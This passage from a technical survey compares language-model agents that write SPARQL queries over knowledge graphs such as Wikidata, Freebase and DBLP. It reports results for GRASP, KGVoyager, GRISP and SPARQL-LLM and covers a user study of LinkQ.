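  OPTIONAL { ?term pq:P582 ?end . }
  FILTER (?start <= "2011-12-31T00:00:00Z"^^xsd:dateTime)
  FILTER (!BOUND(?end) || ?end > "2011-12-31T00:00:00Z"^^xsd:dateTime)
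}
```

Wikidata gives each term in office its own node, much as Freebase does with television appearances. The first line inside the braces leads from a person to such a node, and the second from the node to the office of governor of Ohio. The next two lead to the dates when the term began and ended. `OPTIONAL` keeps governors who are still in office and so have no end date. The two filters keep terms that had begun by 31 December 2011 and had not yet ended.

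The answer is John Kasich, who held the office from 10 January 2011 to 14 January 2019 according to the National Governors Association's *Gov. John Kasich*. A query for any term that overlapped with 2011 would also return his predecessor.

Walter and Bast expect a language model without tools to get the pattern of this query right, because the pattern is common in published Wikidata queries. But the model will almost certainly make up the identifier for the office, and its query may not allow for a missing end date. Exploration supplies the correct identifier, and a test run can reveal the problem with the end date.

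An agent that answered the same question by walking the graph would have to list everyone who has held the office, read the dates of each term and compare them itself. Think-on-Graph would keep only three of those people. With a query, the database checks every term and the model reads only the result.

The advantage grows when a question requires counting. Another example in *GRASP* asks who published the most papers at the top five deep learning conferences. A walk would have to visit thousands of papers and keep a tally, while a query groups the papers by author and counts them. Databases also handle joins easily. The CWQ question about films with Taylor Lautner and costumes by Nina Proctor takes only a few triple patterns that share a variable for the film. The database then finds the films that meet both conditions, a step that agents on GTSQA often missed.

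The database runs the query exactly as the model wrote it, so a wrong relation can produce an empty result, just as missing triples did for ChatKBQA.

### How GRASP explores

GRASP uses one set of instructions for every graph, which gives the graph's name but says nothing about its relations. It also gets no topic entities, so it has to find them itself, unlike most of the walking agents. It has these functions:

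| Function | What it does |
|---|---|
| search_entity | finds entities by the words in their names |
| search_property | finds relations with a similar meaning |
| search_property_of_entity | does the same among the relations of one entity |
| search_object_of_property | finds entities or values to which a given relation leads |
| list | shows up to 10 triples that match a given subject, relation or object |
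| execute | runs a query and returns a table or an error message |
| answer, cancel | end the search with a final query or an explanation of why there is none |

The model alternates between reasoning and function calls until it settles on a query. For the Ohio question, it might search for "governor of Ohio", list a few triples that contain the identifier it finds, and run a draft query without dates, which would return every governor on record. If a result has more than ten rows, GRASP shows only the first five and the last five, so the model has to put the dates into the query instead of looking for Kasich in the full list.

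In a version called GRASP-F, the same model then reviews the final query without seeing the search that led to it. It can accept the query or send it back up to two times.

Walter and Bast tested GRASP on up to 200 questions per benchmark. The scores are F1, which compares the rows that the query returns with those of a reference query:

| Graph | Benchmark | Qwen2.5 72B | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 with feedback |
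|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata | QALD-7 | 73.5 | 66.2 | 79.4 | 81.5 |
| Wikidata | QALD-10 | 61.7 | 66.7 | 72.5 | 70.6 |
| Wikidata | WikiWebQuestions | 68.7 | 71.5 | 75.3 | 75.2 |
| Wikidata | SPINACH | 27.6 | 32.1 | 40.8 | 42.6 |
| Freebase | WebQSP | 40.8 | 46.1 | 52.1 | 62.2 |
| Freebase | CWQ | 29.9 | 23.5 | 44.2 | 58.5 |

SPINACH consists of requests for query help that people posted on a Wikidata forum, which makes it the most realistic and the hardest of the six.

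The low scores on Freebase seem to come partly from the benchmarks' conventions for writing queries. When GPT-4.1 mini also received three similar training questions with their queries, its score rose from 46.1 to 71.0 on WebQSP and from 23.5 to 63.7 on CWQ, but only from 66.7 to 68.1 on QALD-10. Three examples can't teach a model much about Freebase's contents, but they show how the benchmark's queries are written.

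GRASP-F with GPT-4.1 also ran on less familiar graphs, with 50 questions per benchmark. It scored 51.0 on DBLP, a graph of computer science publications, and 52.2 on a graph of research findings. It scored only 20.7 on UniProt, a graph of proteins, and 17.3 on OpenStreetMap.

To measure how much the search functions contribute, Walter and Bast removed them along with the list function, so that Qwen2.5 72B could explore only by running queries. F1 fell by 10 points on SPINACH, by 23 on CWQ, and by amounts in between on the other four benchmarks.

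Choosing the right relation remained difficult even with the functions. Models often invented relations instead of searching for them, even after their queries had failed. On DBLP, they kept looking for a direct link between a paper and its citations, but the graph connects the two through a separate kind of identifier. Soru and Oyewale (2026), in *Towards Researcher Agents for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering*, found the same weakness on DBpedia, a graph made from Wikipedia. Their agent revised its own prompts and code between rounds of testing, and its errors consistently came from choosing the wrong relations, not from SPARQL syntax. The agent in *SAGA* (2026) works out what type of answer the question calls for and records the type of each entity it looks up, to choose relations that fit them.

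### KGVoyager and graphs without an entity index

GRASP can search by name only if someone has first built an index of the graph's entities, 85 million of them for Wikidata. In *KGVoyager*, Wisam and Li (2026) tried to build such an index for each of 28 public graphs, most of them on specialized subjects such as hydrology and toxicology. They succeeded for 21% of the graphs with one database engine and for none with another.

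Their agent, KGVoyager, needs only a list of the graph's classes (its types of entity). They could retrieve that list for 68% of the graphs with the first engine and 96% with the second. The list for DBLP has 35 entries and takes up 2.7 kilobytes, compared with 141 million entries and 21 gigabytes for GRASP's index of the same graph.

KGVoyager therefore looks for a class first and then for an entity within it. One question asks how many papers Jake Grozdanovski has published in the International Conference on Software and Data Technologies. The agent answers it in ten calls:

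1. Three searches find the classes for authors, publications and conferences.
2. A search for "author" finds the relation that links a paper to its author.
3. A search for "published" finds only relations for journals and books.
4. Two look-ups find the conference and the person within their classes.
5. The agent lists the relations around the conference and sees "published in stream", which a further search confirms is the missing link.
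6. It runs a query that joins the two relations and counts the papers. The answer is 1.

Only the fifth step depends on exploration. The search for "published" had missed the relation, which was visible among the conference's edges.

Wisam and Li compared KGVoyager with GRASP on four graphs, giving GRASP its full index. The scores are averages over four language models:

| Graph | Questions | F1, KGVoyager | F1, GRASP | Change in cost | Change in time |
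|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate research | 108 | 69.8 | 67.2 | −42% | −37% |
| Soil carbon | 98 | 71.3 | 68.9 | −45% | −48% |
| Local public services | 88 | 49.7 | 46.9 | −40% | −40% |
| DBLP | 100 | 67.5 | 60.8 | −16% | +20% |

The choice of model affected scores far more than the choice of agent. KGVoyager averaged 78.2 with GPT-6 Sol and 41.9 with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from 2025. Its average lead over GRASP was 3.7 points.

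The stronger model also relied less on the exploration tools. When Wisam and Li removed the tool that lists the relations around an entity, GPT-OSS-120B lost 8.6 points on the soil carbon graph and GPT-6 Sol lost 1.5. GPT-6 Sol probably found the same information by running its own test queries, which both versions of the agent allow.

The developers of the soil carbon graph also supplied a file that describes its classes and relations. An agent that could search this file and run queries, but had no exploration tools, averaged 63.2, against 71.3 for KGVoyager. Most of that gap came from the two smaller models, which scored 19.6 and 9.5 points lower than they did with KGVoyager. Long search results from the file may have filled their context.

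KGVoyager scored zero in all three runs on 156 cases. In 50 of them, the agent abandoned its search, mostly when it ran on smaller models such as GPT-OSS-120B. KGVoyager also can't explore Wikidata, because Wikidata doesn't record types in the standard way.

### How many looks a query needs

In *AutoSchema*, Zhang and Tsuda (2026) kept the agent the same and changed only how it learned the graph's structure. One version read files that people had prepared and checked with the help of a language model, and another explored the live graph through four functions. They tested the agent on 559 questions, each about one biomedical database. On the list questions, gpt-oss-120b averaged an F1 of 19.9 with live exploration, 13.4 with the files and 12.2 with neither.

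In a further test, the agent could call each function only once per question. Its F1 on list questions fell only to 18.5, and its share of correct short answers fell from 26.0% to 24.6%. On questions that span several databases, this model lost more from the restriction, and its list F1 fell from 20.0 to 15.5. The other model tested, gemma4-31b, lost little or nothing on either set. The first call to each function therefore brought most of the benefit when one database was enough. But the restricted agent still explored, since it could use earlier results to choose each function and could revise its query after running it.

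A trained model can also draft the whole query before looking at the graph. Walter and Bast (2026), in *GRISP*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write queries with plain words where the identifiers belong, such as "director" and "place of birth". A program then searches for matching identifiers one at a time, and each choice narrows the options for the next. The table compares this system with GRASP using GPT-4.1, which has no training on the benchmarks:

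| Benchmark | F1, GRISP | F1, GRASP | Seconds, GRISP | Seconds, GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWQ | 82.1 | 47.0 | 5.4 | 37 |
| WebQSP | 79.7 | 52.1 | 4.2 | 30 |
| WikiWebQuestions | 80.4 | 75.4 | 3.6 | 21 |
| QALD-7 | 45.3 | 76.4 | 4.5 | 17 |
| QALD-10 | 38.9 | 71.9 | 8.6 | 22 |
| SPINACH | 33.9 | 43.9 | 15 | 45 |

GRISP, the trained model, scores higher than GRASP on the three benchmarks with thousands of similar training questions. GRASP scores higher on QALD-7, which has 100 training questions, on QALD-10, which has 412, and on SPINACH, which has none. GRISP's weak point is its drafts. When Walter and Bast replaced them with correct ones, its score on QALD-10 rose from 39.6 to 86.9. Unlike GRASP, GRISP can't revise a draft after seeing what the graph contains, and on unfamiliar questions the ability to revise seems to help more than training.

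These F1 scores use a much stricter definition than those published for GraphWalker, the trained walking agent. GraphWalker's F1 takes the best match between any answer given and any correct answer, so one right answer out of ten can earn full marks. On 200 WebQSP questions, Walter and Bast measured 89.1 for GraphWalker by that definition. By their own, GraphWalker scored 42.2 and GRISP scored 79.9. GraphWalker's apparent lead over one-shot readers on WebQSP may therefore be partly due to the scoring.

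### SPARQL-LLM retrieves examples first

A person who writes SPARQL often starts from an existing query and adapts it. Smeros, Emonet and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *SPARQL-LLM*, built a system that works in this way. Before it answers any questions, it indexes example questions with their queries, along with a summary of the graph's classes and the relations each class has. It then handles a question in four steps:

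1. A language model splits the question into parts and names the classes it probably involves.
2. The system retrieves the 20 most similar examples for each part and the 15 most similar classes for each class name.
3. The model writes a query with all of this in its prompt.
4. A program checks the query against the class summary and sends back any errors, usually for no more than three corrections.

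The retrieval happens once, before the model writes anything, as in one-shot retrieval of facts. Only the corrections depend on earlier results.

SPARQL-LLM's main tests come from a contest in translating questions into SPARQL. AKSW (2025), which organizes the contest, named the ARUQULA team winners of both English categories in the first edition. *ARUQULA* (Brei, Bühmann and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that reasons and explores the graph in turns. Smeros and colleagues ran SPARQL-LLM on the same questions after the contest, and its best versions scored higher than the winners in every category. On questions about a company's graph, SPARQL-LLM with GPT-4.1-mini took a median of 2.2 seconds, about 27 times faster than the 59.6 seconds reported for ARUQULA. It cost at most one cent per question.

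The second contest was a live test. According to AKSW's *Second International TEXT2SPARQL Challenge* (2026), the organizers sent questions to each team's running system in April 2026. The table gives F1 for SPARQL-LLM and the two exploring agents, with only the best of ARUQULA's three versions:

| System | Model | DBpedia, English | DBpedia, Spanish | Company, English | Company, German |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
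| SPARQL-LLM | GPT-5.2 | 71.9 | 78.1 | 85.1 | 81.0 |
| ARUQULA | GPT-4.1-mini | 61.4 | 49.0 | 64.4 | 62.3 |
| GRASP | GPT-5.4-mini | 33.0 | 32.9 | 52.6 | 48.9 |

SPARQL-LLM won clearly, but the contest doesn't isolate the effect of its method, because it used a larger model than the two agents did and its examples included the previous year's test questions. The scoring may also have hurt GRASP, because the contest counts every extra column in a result as wrong answers, whereas Walter and Bast's own metric ignores extra columns such as names.

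The system depends most on the examples. Performance fell sharply when Smeros and colleagues removed them. Removing the class summary made little difference on DBpedia, which the models partly know from training. The company graph came without examples, so another language model had to write some.

In 20 of its 43 remaining errors on DBpedia, the query used a relation with the right name but from the wrong one of DBpedia's two sets of relations. In 11 others, the reference query was wrong. For example, the reference query for the country with the highest population returns an Indian village whose population is recorded as 9.2 quintillion.

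Smeros and colleagues also tested SPARQL-LLM on three bioinformatics graphs, where some queries are ten times as long as those in the contest. Its score of 41.4 on UniProt isn't comparable with GRASP's 20.7, because the two tests used different questions and different copies of the data, and SPARQL-LLM had other UniProt queries as examples.

### A system in production and a study of 14 users

SPARQL-LLM runs as a public chat service on Expasy, the website of the SIB Swiss Institute of Bioinformatics, where people can query the institute's graphs in ordinary language. The developers have published the system's test scores, running times and costs, but not how often its answers to users are right. They list a study of user experience as future work.

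Li, Appleby and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Visualization in LLM-Assisted Knowledge Graph Systems*, watched people work with LinkQ, a query-writing agent. Its language model first clarifies the question with the user, then searches the graph for the identifiers it needs and writes a query. Once the user has run the query, the model summarizes the result. On 120 questions about Wikidata, LinkQ was far more accurate than GPT-4 writing queries alone. On multi-hop questions, LinkQ was correct 75.0% of the time, compared with 16.7% for GPT-4.

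The 14 participants worked in AI and data science, mostly on cybersecurity, and all had used both knowledge graphs and language models. Three had helped design LinkQ. In sessions of 60 to 90 minutes, they thought aloud while answering questions with Wikidata and with BRON, a graph of software weaknesses and attacks. The researchers included questions that LinkQ usually gets wrong, and told participants beforehand that it would make mistakes.

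LinkQ displays a diagram marking the current stage of the process, a table explaining the identifiers in the query, and a graph of the query's structure. Participants liked the stage diagram best, and several said it made them trust the system more. Those with experience of knowledge graphs studied the query's structure, and if it looked as they expected, they tended to believe the answer even when it was wrong. Those without that experience never checked a query before running it.

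Some participants made up explanations for LinkQ's wrong answers. When LinkQ returned *Gladiator* as the winner of the 2023 Academy Award for Best Picture, one knew that the film was older but wondered whether its sequel explained the date. When LinkQ returned no vulnerabilities for Google Chrome, another reasoned that a well-supported browser probably has none. Others were more careful. Seven followed links to the sources, and five checked answers against related facts in the graph.

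Li and colleagues think the displays, especially the stage diagram, caused some of the misplaced trust. The study had no group that used LinkQ without the displays, so this is an interpretation of what participants said and did. The participants were experts, and people with less training might check even less.

### What observations of use can show

Watching people use these systems reveals problems that don't show up in benchmarks. GRASP needs an entity index that many public graphs can't supply, but researchers running benchmarks build the index in advance. The LinkQ study found that visible steps can make a wrong answer more convincing. This also matters for agents that walk the graph, because their developers present the recorded path as a reason to trust the answer.

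But neither SPARQL-LLM's production use nor the LinkQ study shows how much exploration helps. SPARQL-LLM explores very little, so its deployment on Expasy shows at most that a fast system with good examples is practical for a public service. LinkQ explores, but every participant used the same system, so the study had no comparison without exploration. Participants' confidence is also poor evidence of accuracy, since several were confident in wrong answers.

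Users also change their questions to suit the system. Some participants in the LinkQ study split a multi-hop question into two, asking first who won Wimbledon in 2019 and then where he was born. They did the step-by-step search themselves, so a log of their questions would contain two easy look-ups instead of one hard question. A high success rate in such a log could mean that the agent explores well or that its users have learned to split hard questions themselves.

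A direct test would randomly assign each incoming question to an exploring agent or to a system that retrieves once, both using the same model and database. Experts would check a sample of the answers without knowing which system produced them. A service like Expasy's could run this test, since it already has users, live graphs and more than 1,000 example queries written by people.
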